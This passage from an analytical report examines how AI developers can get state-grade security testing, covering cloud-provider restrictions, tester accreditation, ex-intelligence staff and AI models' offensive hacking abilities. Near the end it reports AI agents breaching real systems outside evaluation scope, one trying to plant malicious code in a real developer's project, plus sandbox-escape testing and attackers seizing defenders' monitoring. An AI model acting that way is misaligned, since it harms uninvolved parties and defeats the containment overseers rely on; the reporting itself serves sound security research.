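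As a compromise, several contractors offered to let military testers work alongside the contractors' own red teams. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but did not consider it equivalent to an independent test. A year later, DOT&E reported that the contracts still had the same problem and that it was planning assessments of cloud infrastructure with AWS.

Congress then required the Pentagon, in section 1553 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, to write a plan for testing commercial clouds that hold classified data. Future contracts for such clouds must permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the provider's infrastructure, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*. Existing contracts were harder to deal with. Alex Rossino, a market analyst quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty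 DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023), estimated that the Pentagon would have to review dozens of them, if not hundreds.

The first assessment under the new law took place between April and June 2024. Military testers examined the infrastructure behind a commercial office software suite for the Pentagon's secret network, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)-Related Enterprise Information Technology Initiatives*. DOT&E planned to publish its findings only in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell how well the provider did. DOT&E also lists a 2024 report on Oracle's cloud, but it was still calling for comprehensive testing of secure clouds that year.

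More than two years therefore passed between the office's public complaint and the first test under the law. The Pentagon was backed by an act of Congress and had a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An ordinary company would have little hope of getting the same access.

Some AI developers are unusually large cloud customers, though. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with AWS, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Before signing, either company might have had more bargaining power than the Pentagon did. The contracts are private, so outsiders don't know whether either company asked for the right to test its provider.

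### The case for keeping customers out

The providers have good reasons for their rules. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* points out that customers often share infrastructure. A failed exploit against a hypervisor could crash other customers' virtual machines, and a successful one could expose their data. If thousands of customers were free to attack the management systems, the provider would also find it harder to identify the spies among them.

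This argument is weaker when a single developer rents an entire building, because a crash would mostly hurt the company that ordered the test. But the building may still depend on management systems that serve other customers.

Providers also say they test these layers themselves. Microsoft runs red-team exercises and penetration tests against the live cloud infrastructure it manages. AWS refers Connect customers, who can't run their own tests, to the product's internal testing programme. All three providers accept reports of flaws from outsiders, and Microsoft and Google pay for many of these reports through bug bounties.

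A provider's own red team may be better than any team a developer could hire. It can study the design and source code, as RAND recommends for testers at SL3, and continue past the point where outsiders have to stop. But the provider decides what the team attacks and how much to publish. Without the full report, a developer can't tell whether the testers spent a week or six months on the management systems, or whether they had help.

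Bug bounties attract a wide range of people, including some very good hackers. In 2024 Google began offering $250,000 to anyone who could break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer running it. Google set aside a machine for these attempts, which is a sensible way to let outsiders attack a hypervisor without endangering customers. The bounty doesn't test whether the provider would notice a real intruder. A state that found a way out of the virtual machine would have little reason to claim the reward, so an unclaimed reward is only weak evidence that states can't do it.

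Audits examine something else again. In a common type called SOC 2, an accounting firm checks whether a company's security controls worked as described over a period of months, usually by looking at samples of records. Suppose a provider has 1,000 secret keys, one of which is long overdue for replacement, and the auditor checks 25 of them at random. The chance of picking the overdue key is 2.5 percent. A state that has stolen the key doesn't need to search for it. (Some government approval schemes for cloud services also require an outside firm to attempt a break-in, which is more useful if the customer can read the results.)

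All of this evidence has some value, because a provider that has no red team, refuses bug reports and fails its audits would be a dangerous place to keep model weights. But Microsoft had all these forms of assurance in 2023, and they did not prevent a Chinese group from using an old Microsoft signing key.

A developer should therefore ask to read the actual reports, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The most useful report would describe a test in which the testers started from a customer's virtual machine and tried to reach the hypervisor, the management systems or another customer's data. It would also state when the defenders noticed them. An outside reviewer who sees only a certificate can confirm that somebody checked the provider, but not how strong an attacker the provider could stop.

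Confidentiality terms can also prevent a developer from sharing test results. AWS, for example, treats the results of a customer's simulated denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, as AWS's own confidential information. A developer that negotiated a deeper test might have to accept a similar condition, and the public would then have to trust the developer's account of the result.

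### Developers that own their data centres

Google can commission a more complete test than any other leading AI developer can, because it runs its models mainly in its own data centres and on chips it designed. It can let one team start with an engineer's laptop and continue through the management systems and the hypervisor to the machines themselves. It still has to protect its cloud customers, and it can't authorise attacks on the factories that make its chips.

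Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position with the models they develop themselves. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its own large data centre in Memphis. Meta owns many of its data centres but has signed large contracts to rent capacity from other companies, so how much a test could cover would depend on where Meta keeps the model being tested.

A developer that owns its data centre can let testers attack it, but owning it doesn't make the defences any better. A cloud provider may have far more experience of protecting data centres than a young AI company. A developer that moved its weights out of a rented data centre so that it could test everything might end up with a less secure building.

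OpenAI rents cloud infrastructure from several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and AWS. Anthropic uses AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack. Anthropic's testers may be able to test more layers of the infrastructure in those data centres, depending on its agreement with Fluidstack.

Using several providers also gives a thief more places to steal the weights from. If three providers hold the same weights and each has, for illustration, an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 14 percent. A thorough test at one provider gives little reassurance about the copies at the other two.

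Testers cannot reach some copies of a model even at the top layer. AWS sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. Amazon states in its documentation that it copies each model into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the model's developer cannot enter. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way, so its testers could attack everything Anthropic controls and still miss the copy that serves Bedrock customers.

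### Joining two tests at the boundary

A developer whose testers may not attack the cloud provider's systems could ask the provider's red team to continue the test. The developer's testers would attack its cloud account until they reached the boundary with the provider's systems, then hand over a record of what they had done. The provider's team would start from the virtual machine where they stopped and try to reach the management systems or the weights. This resembles the joint assessments that contractors offered the Pentagon and has the same weakness, because the provider would partly be assessing its own security. The developer could reduce this problem by having an independent observer watch both stages.

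The developer can also test how much it depends on the provider without attacking the provider. It can give its testers the most powerful administrator login for its own cloud account and see whether they can copy usable weights. This imitates some of what an intruder in the provider's management systems could do. If the testers succeed, such an intruder probably could too. If they fail, the intruder might still have methods that no customer's login provides.

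One defence against such an intruder is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data in memory so that the provider's software cannot read it. The developer's testers can check whether software in the developer's account releases the decryption keys to the wrong program. They usually can't open the provider's machines to attack the processors, but the developer could buy the same model of chip for them to attack in a laboratory.

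## Accreditation and intelligence careers as evidence of skill

After a developer and its suppliers agree on what testers may attack, the developer must choose the testers. Testing firms usually point to certificates from an accrediting body and to staff who used to hack for a government as evidence of their skill.

### What CREST checks in a company

CREST began accrediting testing firms in 2006 and had assessed more than 300 organisations by the end of 2021, according to CREST (2023). A firm has to show that it has insurance, runs background checks on its staff, protects clients' data and follows a sound testing method. It also signs a code of conduct, which gives clients a way to complain.

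Much of the accreditation process is a review of paperwork. CREST's *Accreditation*, an older guide for applicants, describes a review of documents that the firm uploads, with CREST reserving the right to audit the firm on site. A CREST list of requirements from the same period mentions a technical assessment for firms that scan for known flaws, but none for penetration testers.

The firm's staff don't need CREST qualifications either. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that CREST considers their skills, experience and any qualifications. A client that wants testers who have passed a particular exam has to ask for them.

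CREST calls its specification for a penetration test a "minimum set of expectations" and warns that such a test can't guarantee that a client is free of risk. A minimum standard helps a buyer avoid bad firms, but it doesn't help much in picking the best ones.

In August 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that test AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It covers products built on language models, including their prompts, data sources and connected tools. A firm could be excellent at tricking a chatbot without having any experience of breaking into a data centre to copy model weights.

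### Three hours in a laboratory

The Bank of England requires CREST's Certified Red Team Specialist exam as part of CBEST, its scheme for testing banks. According to CREST, the written paper has an hour of multiple-choice questions and two hours on a scenario, which typically covers planning, risk and reporting. The practical exam lasts another three hours. Candidates attack a small lab network from machines that already have the necessary tools, including Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack kit. They also receive a briefing on the attacker they are imitating, with useful details such as the target's user names.

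To pass the practical exam, candidates need two-thirds of the 180 marks for the attack itself and half of the 120 marks for technique and secrecy. A computer awards the technique and secrecy marks according to what the exam laboratory detects. A candidate who passes can therefore use standard tools under time pressure and avoid at least some detection.

The detection score comes closest, among CREST's published requirements, to measuring performance against a defence. But a three-hour exam can't measure patience, which Joyce considered the main strength of the NSA's hackers, because candidates don't have to study a network for weeks or wait for an administrator to log in. The syllabus also refers to common monitoring products, and a state's most valuable targets may have better monitoring.

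A tester who barely passed has the same certificate as one who could have beaten a much harder network. CREST also has an exam for red team managers, with a syllabus that includes threat intelligence and the safe design of implants (CREST, 2025). Neither exam grades candidates on anything like RAND's scale of attackers.

### What CHECK requires

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme that approves firms to test government systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold government security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Team leaders need a higher title than other testers.

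These titles have replaced exam certificates as the condition for renewing CHECK status. The deadline was March 2025 for team leaders and March 2026 for other testers, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. Applicants for a title must still prove their technical competence, but the council also considers their ethics and professional development. According to Cradduck (2025) in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, an exam pass that is valid when a tester applies for a title counts for the next three years, even if it expires sooner.

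CHECK testers try to break in from outside, gain extra access as an insider and move to other machines. They must look for every obvious weakness within the agreed scope. The client gives them network diagrams, and they explain their tools beforehand and tell the client which tests they are running. This is a sensible way to find faults in a government system, but gives testers little chance to show that they can hide from alert defenders.

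The NCSC checks quality mainly by reading samples of the testers' reports. Cradduck, writing for the testing firm Pen Test Partners, said that these reviews had found too many reports that simply reproduced the output of scanning tools. A team leader whose reports fall short can lose CHECK status. The reviews let the NCSC compare firms in a way that ordinary buyers can't, but the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) says that each firm's results will be shared only with that firm. Even the NCSC has little way of knowing what testers missed, because the reports mostly show the flaws they found.

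The guide also warns that the NCSC hasn't assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control equipment, and advises buyers to verify firms' claims. An AI developer would be wise to check a firm's claims that it can test data centres, which contain equipment that most testers have never attacked.

CREST and CHECK certify competence, conduct and method. Neither scheme's published requirements include a trial against defences built to stop state hackers. Such a trial would be expensive, because the examiners would need a realistic network and skilled people to defend it for weeks. Even NSA certification doesn't prove that a red team is skilled enough, since the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that several NSA-certified teams had become too weak to use effectively.

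### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020 hundreds of files from NCC Group, a large British testing firm, turned up on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained material about two CREST exams, one on testing infrastructure and one on web applications. CREST updated the exams and appointed an investigator from outside the security industry.

Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator reviewed about 400 files and found 25 that caused concern. These included "brain dumps", notes that candidates had written from memory after an exam. The inquiry concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014.

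CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It imposed new requirements on the firm but did not expel it. The inquiry found no evidence that NCC Group had approved of the behaviour or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage, and NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reported that nobody had established who posted the files.

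Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. CREST published a statement and a report in August 2021, but kept the investigator's full report secret because it contained information given in confidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) records the angry response from security professionals. The chair of CREST's British branch was also a director of NCC Group, though he took no part in the inquiry. A panel elected by CREST's member firms examined the investigator's findings and made the recommendations.

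The affair is weak evidence against current CREST certificate holders, because the breaches were old and involved few files. But it does point to a weakness in exams that reuse problems. A candidate with good notes can prepare for the exam's network, whereas a red team usually has to work out an unfamiliar one.

### How red-team firms describe their market

Prism Infosec, a security company, studied the firms for the British government department DSIT. It approached 294 organisations and interviewed senior staff at 18 of them in early 2025. The interviewees described fierce price competition, especially for basic penetration tests. They said buyers struggled to tell good firms from bad ones and often chose the cheaper firm. One interviewee said buyers "don't necessarily know what good looks like".

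Quality can fall when buyers can't tell good red-team tests from poor ones. Suppose a good test costs a firm £300,000 to deliver and a poor one £100,000. A buyer might offer £200,000, which would give the poor firm a large profit and the good firm a loss. Over time, good firms would have less reason to invest in research. One interviewee said clients understood that a large red-team exercise would be expensive, so the problem is probably worst for basic tests.

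Firms also have reasons to hide what makes them good. Eleven interviewees mentioned secret tools or methods as a competitive advantage, and showing these to every potential client would make them less secret. Written bids have become even less informative now that any firm can use AI to produce polished answers. Some firms without the necessary skills win red-team contracts and pass the work to specialists.

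When hiring, the interviewees looked for software the candidates had written, security flaws they had found and recommendations from people the interviewees trusted. They valued certificates from bodies such as CREST mainly for tests that regulators require. Some thought repeated exams discourage good people from doing those tests. A buyer who insists on certificates may therefore turn away some excellent testers, though personal recommendations have their own biases.

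One interviewee estimated that their firm spent £750,000 to £1 million a year on tools, research and training. The NSA's GENIE project spent roughly $325 million on tools in a year, more than 200 times as much. The interviewees also said attack tools for Linux and Apple computers lagged well behind those for Windows, which matters for AI developers because their models mostly run on Linux servers.

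The study has serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. Only 6 percent of the organisations approached took part. CREST helped to contact 252 of them, of which only two were willing. The study promised anonymity and rarely reports how many people held a view. Most interviewees sold tests, and a firm that loses contracts to cheaper rivals has an obvious motive to say that buyers can't recognise quality. But a few led teams inside companies such as Starling Bank and Experian, which may buy tests as well as run their own.

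### What former intelligence staff can bring

Many testing firms advertise people who used to work for the NSA, GCHQ or Israel's Unit 8200. These careers are better evidence of experience with state hacking than passing an exam, but a buyer can't ask an intelligence agency for a reference. "Former NSA" could describe someone who led break-ins or someone who wrote reports about them. GENIE had separate groups for running operations and building tools, so an excellent operator may never have written an implant.

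The founders' careers may also be weak evidence of the skill of the people who carry out the test. Jay Kaplan and Mark Kuhr, both formerly of the NSA, founded the testing company Synack in 2013. Synack relies heavily on freelance hackers it vets, so its clients need to judge those freelancers too.

Former operators keep their judgement and habits when they leave government service. They may know how to study a network before touching it, which alerts defenders tend to ignore, and when to pause for a few weeks. They have seen operations fail and may know why. They can use much of this in a commercial test without revealing secrets, and a client can help by giving them enough time.

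When an operator leaves an intelligence agency, the agency keeps its exploits, its hacked machines and cable taps, its intelligence about the target, and the specialists who tested the operator's tools against security products. Taking secret exploits to a new employer would be a crime, and the legal authority to hack foreigners ends with the job. The operator's knowledge also becomes outdated. Someone who left in 2012 learned the trade before most large companies moved their important systems to the cloud.

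Some of these recruits came from the Pentagon's red teams. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* reported in 2015 that private companies and the military's own cyber force had hired away red team members just as demand for them was rising. So some private testers have experience attacking military networks. But the Pentagon's red teams were supposed to imitate state hackers, and they were already falling behind those hackers at the time.

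That chapter also describes an exercise in which defences blocked a Pentagon red team, and the publicly available exploits it had used before no longer worked. DOT&E then supplied tools from two outside developers, which got the team past the defences. This was a single exercise, reported by an office that wanted better tools, but it suggests that the team had needed better tools more than better people.

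### Project Raven

Project Raven shows what former intelligence operators can do when a state supplies the other resources they need. Reuters revealed in January 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence staff had worked on this secret hacking programme for the United Arab Emirates. They worked first through CyberPoint, an American contractor, and later through DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Their targets included foreign governments, militants, journalists and human-rights activists.

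The Americans found flaws in targets' systems, obtained or built tools and planned the attacks, but an Emirati usually launched them. In 2016 the team began using Karma, a tool that could break into an iPhone without any action by its owner. The operators only had to enter a phone number or email address. According to Reuters, they used it against hundreds of people, including the emir of Qatar.

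Reuters reported that the Emirates had bought Karma from a foreign supplier. By the end of 2017, Apple's software updates had made it much less effective, and the operators had lost most of their access to iPhones even though their experience had not changed. The former staff brought valuable skills to Abu Dhabi, and their new employer provided the money, the targets, the tool and protection from local law.

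That protection did not extend to the United States. In September 2021 three former members of the project agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle US charges of breaking hacking and export-control laws. An AI developer could hire people with the same background and give them a generous budget, but it couldn't give them an exploit that its owner will sell only to governments, or permission to attack strangers' phones.

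### The theft at Trenchant

Trenchant, the exploit maker whose tools an executive sold to a Russian broker, is a clearer example of a private company doing state-grade work. The American defence contractor L3Harris formed it from Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, two firms with Australian roots, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

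The executive was Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined Linchpin Labs and rose to general manager of Trenchant, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). According to press reports that Uren cites, Trenchant had separate teams looking for zero-days in iPhones and in the Chrome browser.

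Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them for cryptocurrency. Trenchant had intended to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. The broker also agreed to pay him for technical support. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department put the loss to his employer at $35 million. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

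Uren argued that governments will keep needing such companies. The NSA wants exploits it can use covertly for years and is reluctant to share them. The FBI may have to defend its methods in court, and smaller agencies can't build their own tools. Private firms fill these gaps, so some people who make exploits for states have never worked for one. An AI developer could try to hire them as testers, though they would have to leave their employer's exploits behind.

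An intelligence background also does not guarantee honesty. Williams even ran Trenchant's investigation into a suspected leak and fired one of its researchers. Testing a developer's security teaches skilled testers how to steal its model weights, so the developer should have them copy a harmless marker file instead of the weights and cancel their access as soon as the test ends.

### Trying out the testers

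A buyer can get better evidence of skill than certificates and former employers. It can ask who will carry out the test, what those testers have attacked in the past two years, and how much of it ran on Linux or in the cloud. It can also ask for an anonymised log from an earlier exercise that shows when the defenders first noticed the testers and what help the testers received. A firm will choose a log that makes it look good, but a vague or missing one would be a bad sign.

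A developer could also pay for a trial. It would make two copies of part of its network, with its usual monitoring turned on, and give each of two firms the same foothold in one copy for two weeks. Its defenders would record what they noticed without knowing which firm was which. If £200,000 buys a 12-week attack, two weeks would cost about £33,000 per firm, plus the cost of building the copies. The result would be better evidence of the firms' skill than their certificates are, although two weeks is too short to test their patience. The trial would also only rank the firms against each other, because no state unit would take part.

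## Whether AI narrows the gap between testers and states

A developer can strengthen a red team by hiring better people or by giving it AI models that find flaws and attack networks. Red-team firms saw little promise in AI when Prism Infosec interviewed them for the DSIT study in early 2025. Muncaster reported that most thought AI's abilities were overstated and that cloud computing had changed their services far more.

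That view soon became outdated. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private tests in which a model had to combine several flaws into an attack or work out an undocumented network protocol. On the hardest tasks, leading models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn. Changes to the software around the models between tests may explain part of the rise. Irregular found that the models still had trouble navigating large, messy networks and needed people to set goals and correct mistakes.

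### Mythos Preview and the Firefox test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed them. Each model had to write working exploits for these flaws in the version without the fixes.

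Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. *Section 3*, a summary of the technical document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, describes a test with five attempts at each of 50 crash categories. If the 181 exploits came from those 250 attempts, the success rate was 72 percent. Many of the exploits presumably attacked the same flaws.

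The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox and lacked the real browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need at least one more flaw to escape it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had also written a complete browser attack that combined four flaws to get past the protections of both the browser and the operating system. They withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

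The costs Anthropic published are far below prices on the exploit market. A thousand runs of the model against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In another experiment, the model used public information about known Linux flaws to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. That took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

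These costs could make it worthwhile to use a zero-day in a commercial test. Tierney and colleagues' mid-range price for an exploit was about $1.26 million, far too much to spend on a single client. If a $20,000 search produced a usable exploit, the testers could disclose the flaw straight after the test and still add only about 7 percent to a £200,000 price. But the OpenBSD flaw could only crash a machine, and the Linux exploit used flaws that already had fixes. A new exploit that gets into a well-maintained network would probably cost more than either.

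Mythos Preview found a flaw in a hypervisor, the software that isolates cloud customers from one another, but could not turn it into a working exploit. This failure is especially relevant to AI developers that rent cloud computers.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it hired outside professionals to check some of the results. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of 198 reports.

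### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one part of a break-in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, called a cyber range. In the spring of 2026, according to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

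AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

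GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. More important for espionage, nobody was defending the network, so the model had no need to avoid detection. The result is strong evidence that a model can find its own way through a fairly secure network, but not that it could do so unnoticed, as someone stealing model weights would want to.

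Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement over the model it was compared with, but neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Active defenders also lower AI attackers' success rates. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on undefended ranges, but only 0 to 55 percent of the time against AI defenders. A later paper by some of the same researchers describes this as a reduction *of* 0 to 55 percent, which would be a weaker result. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders because simple ranges may soon be too easy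 to measure anything.

### Twenty imitation state attacks

That later paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could imitate particular state hackers. Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions based on MITRE's public profiles of five groups, including Cozy Bear, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign, and Sandworm, the Russian sabotage unit. Each imitation attacked two networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation, and faced two different AI defenders on each, for a total of 20 attacks.

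The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings. The attacker then received an entry point and a list of goals, and the contest lasted about five and a half hours. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, each taking over 2 to 12 machines. In eight of them, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring program and used it to control other machines. All ten attacks on the military network failed or ended in stalemate, as the attackers stopped trying new approaches and kept repeating the same scans.

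The design of the network therefore mattered more than which group the model was imitating or which defender it faced. In earlier work by Balassone and colleagues, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military range and 4 hours to take over a company one. More time might have changed the result, but the researchers thought the attackers had stopped making progress well before the end.

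Balassone and colleagues concluded that individuals can now operate like state hackers, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the networks. In the successful attacks, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the model used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. But each profile contains dozens of techniques, many of which are common to most intrusions. The researchers didn't test an attacker without a profile, so they can't tell how much of the match came from imitation. The profiles are also based on public reports, so even a model that followed one perfectly would not have copied the group's secret tools or undetected operations. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attack software and one of the defenders.

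A red team could still use this approach. An AI model can prepare and run five different imitations in days, while a European bank test requires only three scenarios, which take months to prepare. Opus 4.6 was well behind the best models by the end of 2026, so the same experiment with a newer model might go differently on the military network.

### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attackers the company caught using its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concluded that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. A Russian espionage operator, several criminals and a lone activist had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

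The Russian operator, whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The NSA once sought $5.5 million to test its implants against security software, and a small team can now automate much of that work.

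AI helped criminals work faster. One went from a single stolen developer login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated search of the software in network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. State groups prefer to attack this kind of equipment, but many suspected flaws turn out to be useless.

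Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it could see only attackers who used its models and got caught. None of the hacking cases involved its strongest models. The cases also don't show that an individual can match a state against a well-defended target. One criminal's breaches mostly began with login secrets he had collected from 1.8 million Android apps and from developers' accounts. Companies could have stopped many of those attacks by keeping their secrets out of public code. The finding is more convincing for ordinary state espionage, such as i-Soon's cheap email break-ins, than for the operations in RAND's top grade.

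A wider sample gives a less dramatic picture. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how much AI had helped and how much harm it could do. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. Most attackers used AI to prepare, for example by writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

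In November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI frameworks originally built for red teams (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urges organisations to prepare for more capable attackers.

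### Cheap labour for both sides

The fastest Zero Energy run cost about $9 an hour. A £200,000 red-team test that buys 11 person-months of work costs roughly $150 an hour. At $9 an hour, matching the labour of an OC4 operation would cost about $1.8 million, compared with about £22 million for human testers.

An hour of a model's work may achieve more than an hour of a person's, or the model may waste it on repeated scans. Someone also has to supervise the models and check their findings. When AISI used models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, the models found some, but the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. Even so, a shortage of labour is no longer a good reason for a rich AI developer to accept a small test.

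Cheap AI labour probably helps testers more than states on a single well-defined target, even though both can buy it, because labour has diminishing returns. A team of four that gains the equivalent of 100 workers can search parts of a network it would never otherwise have reached. A state unit that already has 100 people gains less from another 100, unless it uses them to attack more targets.

The effect on zero-days is harder to judge. Models can find flaws that people missed for decades, which threatens states' stockpiles. At the rediscovery rates measured before AI, a state holding three separate zero-days had about a 1 percent chance of losing them all within a year. If AI raised the yearly chance of discovery to 70 percent for each flaw, a figure used here only as an illustration, that chance would rise to about a third. Defenders are finding flaws quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla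 to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anyone else with a similar model could find many of the same ones. A fix also helps attackers at first, because they can use a model to compare the old and new code, work out the flaw and attack companies that have not updated yet. By the autumn, the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An AI developer that runs its models on Linux has to keep up with all of these fixes.

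While the backlog lasts, it favours states over testers, because states can keep and use unfixed flaws that testers would normally report. China's flaw-reporting rule also covers flaws that companies find with AI, so better models could give the Chinese state more zero-days.

### Who can get the best models

For now, approved testers may have an advantage in access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, by invitation only, for defensive work. It also lets approved security professionals do work that its safeguards would otherwise block. An attacker with an ordinary account has to trick the model. OpenAI reported that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still did not refuse about one in twelve, although a user who keeps trying may attract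 attention.

States can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's monitoring. According to AISI, these trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the lag had since narrowed. AISI warned that this might not hold for the more recent jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview. A state could also steal the weights of a leading model and run it without safeguards.

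Unlike banks and power companies, AI developers can let testers use a model that nobody outside the company has yet, with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic already has unreleased models try to escape its isolated test environments, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. A red team with such a model might have a better tool for finding flaws than any foreign state has, at least for a few months.

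### Agents that attack the wrong target

Testers who use AI agents also have to keep them within the agreed scope. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. In some cases, the models had been connected to the internet by mistake. In an AISI test, evaluators deliberately gave the model internet access, and it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

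Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving its models partly to poor containment and partly to the models' willingness to do harm to pursue a narrow goal. The company paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, the model must work in a sealed environment with no internet access. Its instructions must specify what it may attack, and a monitor must stop the run if the model goes beyond those targets.

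A red team attacking a client's live network can't seal it off in this way. The network connects to suppliers, cloud services and employees' personal accounts, and a password that an agent finds may open any of them. A human tester knows to stop and ask before using a supplier's password, but an agent might use it and break into a company that never agreed to the test. That company could sue the testing firm. The firm can monitor every action and require human approval before the agent enters a new system, but each approval reduces the time the agent saves.

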